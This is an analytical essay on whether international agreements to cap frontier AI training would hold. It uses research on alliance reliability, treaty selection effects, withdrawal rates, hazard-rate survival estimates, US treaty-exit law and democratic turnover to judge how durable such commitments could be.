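Military alliances are like AI restraint, and unlike most treaties, in that keeping the promise can require a large sacrifice when the time comes. Early statistical studies suggested that states should expect their allies to join them in war only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared states' conduct with what each treaty had actually promised, and found that they honoured about 75% of their commitments. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) reported the same figure. Some pacts require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions, so staying out of an ally's war does not always break a promise. For example, the American commitment under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization covered communist aggression, so the United States did not breach that treaty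 by staying out when India fought Pakistan in 1971.

Those data stopped at the end of the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended them to 2003 and found that states kept 50% of their commitments, with a steep fall after 1945. The newest estimate comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, who find in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They also find lower reliability since 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that drop.

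Much of the range from 50% to 75% comes from differences in how studies decide whether a state kept its commitment. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Storm (2023) points out that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having joined a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. Arms deliveries and military bases do not count. By this measure, the United States has honoured none of its alliance commitments since 1945, even though most of its alliances have lasted. It had promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, which went to war with each other in 1969.

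Storm's more important objection is that war tests only some alliances. War tested just 19% of the defence pacts in force between 1945 and 2003, against 53% in the earlier period. Aggressors pick out members of doubtful alliances, so an alliance that everyone believes in may never be tested. Alliances are therefore probably more reliable than the figures suggest.

Agreements to restrain AI would not benefit from this bias. A strong alliance deters the attack that would test it, but a cap on training runs comes under pressure whenever a company or an army could gain from a larger model, even if everyone firmly believes the cap will hold.

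### Promises that states would have kept anyway

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states generally comply with their treaties, mostly for reasons other than punishment. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended help and consultation over penalties.

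Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but rejected the advice. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after rehearsals are cut, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras now play easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that require what they already meant to do, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary. Because of this selection effect, neither is much evidence about a treaty that requires more. Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

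They illustrate the point with a repeated game like the earlier one, in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can cut them or cheat. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the example, which uses a discount factor of 0.95. A cap on frontier AI would be a deep cut, because the leading companies are spending heavily to exceed any level it might set.

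Arms control gave Downs and colleagues some support. The first strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing level and let submarine-launched missiles increase. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious and had the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Downs and colleagues conceded that the treaties at the end of the Cold War were deeper, with START cutting warheads by about 40%, but doubted how much of this was due to the treaties, since the Soviet system was collapsing. They also considered the 1987 ozone agreement shallow.

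They also argued that trade rules became stricter only as penalties became more certain. Under the old trade regime, an accused state could block a ruling against itself. The World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objects. But Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. A likely explanation is that a trading partner can always raise its own tariffs in reply, whatever the treaty's enforcement terms. States could respond similarly to a breach of an AI cap, by racing again, but only if they could still catch up with the cheater.

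The best-known statistical dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign loans. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes a breach. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the promise matters anyway because breaking it damages a government's reputation with investors. Acceptance gives investors a clear standard for judging the government, brings regular IMF consultations, and attracts outsiders who may press the government to comply. After controlling for other measurable differences, Simmons found that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

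*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Before any adjustment, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But countries chose whether to sign. The IMF encourages them to sign when it thinks they are ready, and the clearest sign of readiness is that they have already lifted their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before signature. After adjusting statistically for unrecorded motives, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, Von Stein found that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

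Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence that it screens does not show that it fails to constrain. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong statistical assumptions, and calculated that selection bias accounts for little of the difference between the two sets of results. It is still unclear how much the legal promise added. However, the finding that restrictions fell before signature does not depend on the disputed method, and it suggests another explanation for a result from Hoffman's team, which found larger effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact at signing than in those that measured it later. The team credited the negotiations with changing governments' outlook, but governments that improved their conduct in order to sign would produce the same pattern.

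Screening has some value to a rival. If only governments that mean to hold back will sign a demanding AI treaty, a rival can learn about a government's intentions from its signature, even if the treaty never changes a decision. One practical test is what a state did in the years before it signed. A government that had already turned down large training runs at some sacrifice would deserve more trust than one that signed while its companies were building bigger data centres. But this information loses its value when a government with different aims takes over. Investors are also unlikely to discourage violations in AI as Simmons argued they do in finance. They dislike governments that block payments, but many would welcome one that lifted a cap on AI.

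### How often states leave

The most reassuring figures are on durability. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations, in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) and a follow-up brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). About a fifth were suspensions imposed by the organisation. States withdrew voluntarily 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year, and the pace has not risen recently. Even if the average country belonged to only 25 organisations, four withdrawals a year would end fewer than one membership in a thousand.

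States also don't carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, often because the threat was a bargaining move. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Around half of the states that do leave later rejoin. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

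These habits would be less reassuring in an AI agreement. A country that rejoins UNESCO after some years resumes roughly its old position, but one that left an AI cap for three years could return with models the cap had forbidden. Even a threat to leave could push rivals to prepare to race. Most organisations also require little of their members, so the low exit rate is partly a selection effect.

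The brief is more useful on who leaves and when. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have drifted away from those of other members, and when their relative power is declining, because their bargaining position will only get worse. A rising state has reason to wait for better terms. Under an AI cap, the greater risk of withdrawal would therefore come from a party that believed it was falling behind. Withdrawals also cluster in periods of geopolitical turmoil, as they did in the late 1930s and around 1950, and the recent lapse of nuclear and mine treaties fits that pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, so negotiators need not assume that penalties in an AI treaty will drive members out.

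In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only a few were formal organisations of the kind these data cover, and the list did not include the largest and most powerful organisations.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

A yearly hazard rate, h, turns such records into a forecast. A commitment survives one year with probability 1 − h and, if the hazard stays constant, n years with probability

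S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ.

At an illustrative 5% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To find when half of such commitments will have ended, set (1 − h)ⁿ equal to ½, which gives

n = ln(½) / ln(1 − h).

For h = 5% this is 13.5 years. Small differences in the yearly risk add up to large differences over time:

| Hazard rate per year | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 20 years | Half have ended after |
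|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 years |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 34 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 years |

The annual hazard rate can also be calculated from the share of commitments that survived. If 30 of 40 comparable commitments were still in force after ten years, the hazard rate was 1 − 0.75^(1/10), or about 2.8% a year.

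The 75% for alliances is the chance that a promise is kept once a war has tested it, not a yearly rate, so it can't go directly into the formula. The hazard rate is the chance of a test in a given year multiplied by the chance of failing it. A commitment that faces a serious test one year in five and fails a quarter of its tests has a hazard rate of 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. With the 50% failure rate that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found, it would be 10%.

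A constant hazard is a simplification, and a rate estimated from old treaties will tend to be too low for new ones. Suppose half of a group of new agreements face a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 9%. The average is 5% at first, but the fragile agreements tend to end sooner, so after ten years the average among the survivors is about 3.4%. A treaty that has lasted for decades is probably one of the lower-risk ones, but a new AI agreement has no such record, so estimates of its risk should start at the higher average for new agreements.

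### Choosing a figure for AI

No past agreement capped a general-purpose technology while the parties were competing to lead in it, so any starting figure depends on which cases seem closest. The rate of withdrawal from international organisations, under 0.1% a year on the rough assumption above, is far too low for a promise that would require its parties to give up a great deal. The alliance record is closer because the stakes are also high, although it covers promises of help between allies rather than restraint between rivals.

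How often a cap comes under serious strain matters as much as how states behave when it does. If new chips, new training methods or a political crisis tested a cap every second year, and it failed a quarter of those tests, its yearly risk of collapse would be 12.5% and its chance of lasting ten years about 26%. With one test every five years, the yearly risk would be 5% and the chance of lasting ten years about 60%. In the earlier example of two states that can race or restrain, mutual restraint stayed possible until the yearly risk passed about 18%, so neither rate makes the deal irrational from the start. A cap with a 26% chance of lasting a decade has about a 67% chance of lasting three years, so it could also be worth having if a rival needed reassurance for only two or three years.

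An indefinite ban on superintelligence would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century, even if its risk of failing were just 2% a year. Such a ban would have to become less likely to fail as it ages, or last long enough for something else to replace it.

These figures all count only detected breaches, so a state that trained a forbidden model in secret would be recorded as compliant.

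## Checking who can lawfully undo the commitment

A government may be able to escape a promise to restrain AI lawfully, by revoking an order, repealing a law or giving notice that it is leaving a treaty. Its rivals then have no violation to punish. How easily a government can escape this way depends largely on the legal form of the promise.

A commitment that is harder to make is not always harder to undo. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, yet most lawyers think the president can withdraw from one without Congress's approval. An ordinary statute takes fewer votes to pass, but the president cannot repeal it alone. The table ranks the American forms of commitment from easiest to hardest to undo.

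| Legal form | Who can end it | Vote needed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or non-binding pledge | President | None | Same day |
| Executive order | President | None | Same day |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | President | None | After any notice period it contains |
| Treaty, or agreement approved by both houses | President, on the mainstream view of treaties; disputed for some agreements that Congress approved | None, if the president can act alone | After notice, usually six months or a year |
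| Treaty protected by a statute against exit (NATO) | President with the Senate, or Congress by law | Two-thirds of senators voting, or an act of Congress | After the vote and a year's notice |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Majorities in both houses and a signature, or two-thirds of both houses without one | As fast as Congress can pass a bill |
| Constitutional amendment | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states | Months at least |

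A president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A statute is harder to undo, partly because a repeal usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while his administration arranged a sale. A president could do the same with a cap on AI training that only federal prosecutors could enforce.

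A country can repeal even a constitutional rule quickly once public opinion turns. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcohol across the United States from January 1920. Congress proposed its repeal in February 1933, and enough states had agreed by December.

### How the United States makes agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) sorts American agreements by who authorises them. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can instead approve an agreement by a simple majority in both houses. It sometimes votes on the finished text, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement, but far more often it passes a law authorising the president in advance. Presidents can also make some agreements alone, under their own constitutional powers. All of these bind the country under international law, unlike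 a political commitment, which the president can drop at any time.

Scholars generally agree that a president may withdraw alone from an agreement that the president could make alone. They disagree about agreements that Congress approved after the negotiations, especially trade agreements. But even after a president leaves an agreement, the statute that Congress passed to carry it out stays in force unless it contains a clause ending it along with the agreement. The law implementing the trade deal with South Korea has such a clause. Without one, an American cap on AI training could outlive the treaty it was written to implement.

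Congress can also end agreements against a president's wishes. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and ordered the government to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa. When a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, the statute prevails in American law, although the United States is still in breach towards the other parties.

### The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and five other powers promised relief from sanctions in return. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment, and nobody signed it. Much of the American relief came through waivers that the president had to renew at intervals of 120 days to a year. A successor could restore those sanctions simply by not renewing the waivers. Trump announced the American exit on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors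 were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. The sanctions were back within six months, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. The UN Security Council had endorsed the deal, which some observers thought made parts of it binding, but the endorsement did not slow the exit.

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 through an executive agreement, also without a Senate vote. This one had an exit clause, which barred parties from giving notice during the first three years and delayed any exit until a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden won that election and rejoined in February 2021. Huikuri and Shim (2024) calculate in *Never Let Me Go* that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days.

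The clause gave much less protection the second time, because the three-year bar had expired. Trump gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America: Withdrawal* (2025).

President Obama made both the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement without the Senate, and President Trump could leave both without it, but leaving Paris took longer because of its exit clause. The delay was little burden to the first Trump administration, because each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. A notice period in an AI treaty would be more useful to rivals if the cap and the inspections stayed in force until it ended.

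Huikuri and Shim also examined the exit terms of 2,536 investment treaties. They found that democracies that export capital demand longer lock-in periods from less democratic partners, and accept them too because the terms apply to both sides. The United States would face the same trade-off in any AI agreement with China, since an exit clause strict enough to bind China would also bind the next American president.

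### Leaving a treaty without the Senate

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. In the nineteenth century presidents ended them together with Congress or the Senate, but in the twentieth they increasingly acted alone. In December 1978, for example, Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan.

Twenty-five members of Congress, led by Senator Barry Goldwater, sued President Carter over his decision to end the treaty. A district court ruled that he needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses. The appeals court disagreed, mainly because the treaty's exit clause placed no condition on the president. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the district court to dismiss the case without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty alone. Four justices thought Congress and the president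 should resolve the dispute themselves. Justice Powell thought the suit was premature because the Senate had not formally objected. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the substance. He relied on the president's power to decide which Chinese government to recognise, so his reasoning would not cover most treaties.

Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties without Congress's approval. When 32 members of the House challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a court held that they were not entitled to sue. According to Just Security, the mainstream legal view is that a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without Congress if international law permits the withdrawal and neither the Senate's original consent nor a statute restricts it. The law professor Harold Koh disagrees. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International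 Agreements* (2018), he argued that Congress should take part in leaving agreements it had a substantial part in making, and he included the Paris Agreement among them.

Under the mainstream view, Congress still has a way to protect a treaty. In December 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and barring the use of public money for an unauthorised exit. Under Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 test, presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the expressed will of Congress.

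No court has tested the NATO law, and it may not hold. Congress had earlier required 120 days' warning before any notice of exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over its members' territory. The Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that warning, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. A court could rule on a withdrawal from NATO only if someone with the right to sue brought a case, and the House members in the missile case did not have that right. A similar law protecting an AI treaty would make leaving politically harder, but a foreign government could not count on a court to stop the president.

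### The order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 of them outside the UN system. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes climate bodies and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For the UN entities, withdrawal meant that the United States would stop participating in or funding them as far as the law allowed. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) says the practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already disengaged from some of the bodies. The review behind the order continued, and in September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, according to an Associated Press report relayed by the Chinese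 news site Huanqiu (2026).

The most important entry for judging treaties is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent of the Paris Agreement. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) notes that no other country has ever left it. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1992, but Trump did not consult the Senate about leaving. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The Senate's vote did not delay the exit beyond the notice period the treaty already required.

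That vote may still make it harder to return. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) reports the law professor Jean Galbraith's argument that the Senate's original consent still stands and that a later president could use it to rejoin. If she is wrong, rejoining would take another two-thirds vote in the Senate, which would make the withdrawal harder to undo than the original commitment was.

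### Whether treaties last longer

Treaties outlast other American agreements. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. Only 5% were treaties, and the rest were executive agreements, including those that Congress had authorised. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped out of the State Department's annual list of agreements in force, as a fifth of them did. He then estimated how much being a treaty changed an agreement's risk of ending in any year, controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

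A typical agreement had about a 14% chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and about a 40% chance if it was an executive agreement. Nyarko also gives cumulative hazards of 0.15 and 0.5, which add up the risk over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 means the chance of ending is 1 − e^(−0.5), or roughly 40%. Spread evenly over 30 years, these hazards come to about 0.5% a year for treaties and 1.7% a year for executive agreements.

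Nyarko's explanation is that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that presidents attempt it only for serious promises. If so, the treaty form should matter more when a president has little Senate support. It did, but only slightly. Treaties had a 73% lower yearly risk of ending under presidents with weak support and a 69% lower risk under those with strong support. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, the result is also largely a selection effect, because presidents use treaties for promises that were already likely to last, and Senate approval doesn't make those promises harder to break.

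Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko's study ignores how long each agreement was meant to last. The United States made four successive food agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would record the end of such an agreement as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Among 76 American agreements in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. She also pointed out that a permanent treaty may be so vague that it requires almost nothing.

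Given her criticism, the real difference in reliability is probably smaller than Nyarko's figures suggest. Still, a ratified treaty on AI would show a rival that some of the president's opponents supported it at the time, which an executive agreement would not. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and no president in Nyarko's period could reach that without votes from the other party.

### Britain, the European Union and Germany

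Few constitutions specify who may withdraw the country from a treaty. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, found such a rule in 43 of 190 constitutions, 39 of which require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. Elsewhere the executive has usually acted alone.

In the United Kingdom, no parliament can bind the next. In 2011 Parliament passed a law under which an early election generally needed the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons. In 2019 the government could not get those votes, so Parliament set an early election by passing a short new law by simple majority. A British AI law that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal would be no safer. British courts can stop ministers from acting without Parliament's approval, as the Supreme Court did in 2017 when it ruled that the prime minister needed that approval to start leaving the European Union.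 Parliament then approved, and she sent the notice of withdrawal that March.

Changing a European Union law takes agreement among many more people. The Commission has to propose the change, and a majority of the European Parliament has to accept it. Normally, 55% of the member governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, must also agree. A single national election therefore cannot undo the AI Act. But once the institutions agreed, the EU postponed some of the Act's duties within months, so requiring many parties to agree gives little protection when they all come under the same pressure.

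A court can sometimes force a legislature to keep a long-term promise. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, mindful of its responsibility to future generations. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a 2019 climate law fell short because it set no adequate path for cutting emissions after 2030. The court reasoned that using up so much of the country's remaining emissions budget by 2030 would force drastic limits on people's freedom later. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to fix the law. Parliament amended it in the summer of 2021, moving the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

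The judges left the choice of measures to politicians, who in 2024 loosened the law's yearly limits for individual sectors. The constitutional duty made the goal hard to drop but left the measures fairly easy to relax. A court could protect an AI limit in the same way only if it found a suitable duty in the constitution, perhaps in the state's obligation to protect life.

### The objection to binding successors

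Any device that stops a later government from changing course also stops the voters who elected it. Hohnerlein (2022), in *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy*, sets out the objection that democratic law must be open to revision by vote as well as made by vote. On this view, losing a vote is acceptable partly because the minority can later become the majority and reverse the decision. If change needs a supermajority, or the consent of every party to a treaty, people who like the existing rule have an unfair advantage.

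Hohnerlein finds it insufficient to reply that an elected parliament consented to the treaty, because a past majority has no better claim to rule than a present one. Another reply is to let parliaments override treaties at home, as British, American and German law allows. Canada and Uruguay legalised cannabis in open breach of the UN drug conventions. Hohnerlein thinks a power to override treaties undermines the purpose of making them and does little for democracy, since fear of lost reputation and economic costs still deters most governments from using it.

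Hohnerlein would instead limit what governments may promise. A treaty can justifiably bind later majorities if it protects rights or democracy, or if it deals with a problem that states need common rules to solve. Politicians should not use a treaty merely to lock in a domestic policy. Problem-solving treaties should normally also include a way to reform them and a right to leave after some time. Bavaria's constitutional court took a similar view of an agreement among the German states on gambling, holding that a state should normally be able to leave after one parliamentary term.

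A cap on frontier AI would pass the first part of this test if the danger crosses borders, which is the usual argument for a cap. The right to leave is harder to reconcile with a permanent ban on superintelligence, because rivals would know that each new parliament could lawfully end the ban.

The German climate ruling suggests a further reply, that failing to act can bind successors too. If unrestrained development produced systems that people could not control, later majorities would lose far more choices than a treaty could take from them. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such a loss is, which supporters and opponents of restraint disagree about.

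### Hard to undo, hard to obtain and hard to update

The Senate approved only 19 treaties during Obama's presidency, the fewest under any president since Gerald Ford. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes how executive agreements replaced treaties and how non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both. An American president who insists on an AI treaty may therefore get no agreement at all. An executive agreement would be easier to make but may last only until the next president takes office.

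A rigid limit also becomes outdated. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations and training methods become twice as efficient every year. After five years, the cap would allow models that would have needed 32 times as much computing when the parties signed, and lowering it would normally require every party's consent. The drug conventions partly avoid this problem by letting a majority update the lists of banned substances, although no majority can remove cannabis, because the text of the 1961 convention itself names it. An AI treaty could similarly put its compute threshold in an annex that a technical body can change. That body would then have the power to weaken the commitment, since it could raise the threshold as well as lower it.

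Koremenos's research suggests using short, renewable agreements. She argues that when conditions are hard to predict, states can commit more credibly for a few years than permanently. The 1962 coffee agreement limited each country's exports for a fixed period, and its members renegotiated the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983 as African production grew. Short terms would let states adjust an AI cap as the technology changed. But an AI developer, unlike a coffee exporter, might gain a lasting lead in the months between two agreements. Companies could spend the last year of each term preparing a training run to start if the talks failed.

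## Checking whether it would survive a change of government

Legal exits matter only when someone in power wants to use them. Elections regularly bring such people to power through turnover, the replacement of a government by one with different supporters or aims. A Chinese negotiator weighing an American promise to cap AI training therefore has to judge whether future presidents would keep it. Political scientists have tested for decades whether turnover makes democracies poor partners, mostly by studying military alliances, and the results are mixed.

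### Whether democracies are less reliable partners

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Gartzke and Gleditsch gave two reasons to doubt that elected governments will keep their commitments. Parties take turns in office, and each wants to steer benefits to its own supporters, which may mean dropping its predecessor's promises. Following foreign policy also takes time and effort for most voters, so organised interest groups have more influence over it than their numbers would justify. Gartzke and Gleditsch tested the argument on whether states intervened in wars on behalf of their allies, and concluded that democracies were less reliable.

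Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, accepted that changeable public opinion makes it hard for democratic leaders to sustain a commitment, but found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than others. Gartzke and Gleditsch thought an alliance's duration was a poor guide to whether its members would fight for each other. If a democracy's informal promises are worth little, it has the most to gain from writing them down, so it may keep formal alliances for longer without being any more willing to fight.

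Those who expect a state's promise to survive a change of government have usually credited democratic institutions. Charles Lipson argued in 2003 that democratic politics is open enough for partners to see a change coming, and that leaders replace one another without disturbing the constitution. Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that agreements are more believable when legislatures help make them, because an executive that has had to win over legislators is less likely to promise something the country will not deliver.

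Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, came closest to testing the effect of turnover. They studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 and checked whether a state was more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date after a new leader took power with support from different domestic groups than the previous one. Such a change made an early end more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies. On this evidence, an election that replaces one party with another is less dangerous to an alliance than a coup or succession that brings a new group to power in a dictatorship.

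The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Leeds's 2003 study of wartime alliances counted broken promises and found that non-democracies were more likely to break theirs. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds report in *Careful Commitments* that democracies tend to promise less. Narrow promises are easier to keep, but a democracy that never promised to fight will look unreliable in a study that counts only interventions.

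Early termination is the more relevant measure for AI restraint, because a cap requires its parties to stay in the agreement and keep to the limit, not to send troops. That favours the optimists, but later research by two members of the same team suggests that their result may not carry over to AI. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were more consistent than non-democracies in alliances, votes at the United Nations and economic sanctions after a new leader arrived with different supporters. Trade policy, however, became more likely to change in both kinds of state.

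Trade agreements move money between groups at home, so a new government's supporters have a direct interest in rewriting them. A cap on frontier AI would do the same, because it would hold back chipmakers, data-centre builders and AI companies while protecting people who may never notice the benefit. Such a cap is therefore probably more like a trade agreement than an alliance, and anyone judging a promise to keep one should not assume that democratic institutions will make it more stable.

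The record on trade rules gives further reason for caution. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, pointed out that the most frequent violators of World Trade Organization agreements were well-functioning democracies with competitive elections. She compared democracies' illegal favours to particular industries, such as subsidies and tariffs, between 1980 and 2003. Governments were more likely to break the rules where they won power district by district, as in the United States and Britain, than where seats followed each party's share of the national vote. In a district-based system, a party gains by helping an industry concentrated in places it needs to win.

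Rickard's main example is the 30% tariff that President George W. Bush imposed on steel imports in March 2002. He had promised in the 2000 campaign to help steelworkers in Ohio and West Virginia, and his party needed votes in steel-producing states that November. The WTO ruled the tariff illegal in November 2003, and the European Union, Japan and China prepared to retaliate. Bush withdrew it the next month, more than a year after the election. Some voters probably rewarded the breach. A government that wanted to lift an AI cap could hope for similar rewards in places that depend on building chips or data centres.

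Newer evidence also weakens the idea that democracies are naturally cooperative. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) tracked states' memberships in international organisations from 1816 to 2023. Overall, a 0.1 rise in a country's democracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with about one more membership. But when they split the data into 11-year windows, they found a strong link only in the years just after the Second World War and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. They found no general link between democracy and leaving organisations, although departures are so rare that a weak link would be hard to detect. They measured how democratic each country was, so their results cannot show what happens when one party replaces another.

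### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

Voters could make a promise last by punishing the leader who drops it. James Fearon developed this idea, known as audience costs, in a 1994 theory of international crises. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home. Leaders who expect this will avoid empty threats, so the other country has reason to believe the threats it hears. Fearon thought democracies generate higher audience costs than dictatorships and so can signal their intentions better.

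Michael Tomz tested the first part of the argument in a survey experiment, published in 2007, with more than a thousand American adults. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out from the start. In the other, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The outcome for the neighbour was the same, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Participants read about the broken threat directly and knew nothing about the president's party or record, whereas real voters may not notice a broken threat, or may forgive a leader they like.

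Evidence from real crises is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that no crisis since 1945 shows audience costs at work. They wrote that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in 2012 that the data used to show that democracies make more effective threats were unsuited to the question. In their own dataset of military threats and outcomes, democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states.

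Jessica Weeks had raised a different objection in 2008, that earlier studies had lumped all dictatorships together. A leader faces audience costs when some group at home can combine to remove him, when that group dislikes backing down, and when foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. A ruling party's senior officials can meet these conditions as well as voters can. Using 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999, Weeks estimated how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, which would suggest that it doubted the challenger's resolve. Targets responded this way about 27% of the time when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, 44% when it was a new democracy, and 48% when one person controlled its appointments and security services. Researchers who corrected coding errors in the same dispute data reported in 2017 that the differences between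 regimes disappeared, so these percentages deserve little weight. The three conditions are still useful for judging whether a particular leader faces audience costs.

All of this research is about threats, where a president who backs down looks weak. A president who abandons a limit on AI that also binds China can instead claim to be standing up to a rival, and an opponent who wants to keep the limit may be the one accused of weakness. Voters would probably still disapprove somewhat of the inconsistency. In 2015 Jack Levy, Michael McKoy, Paul Poast and Geoffrey Wallace published an experiment on presidents who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it, and found that Americans disapproved of that too. But Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf found in 2019 that presidents could reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining that the national interest required it. A president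 abandoning an AI limit could cite new intelligence about the rival, or a discovery that made the limit seem pointless.

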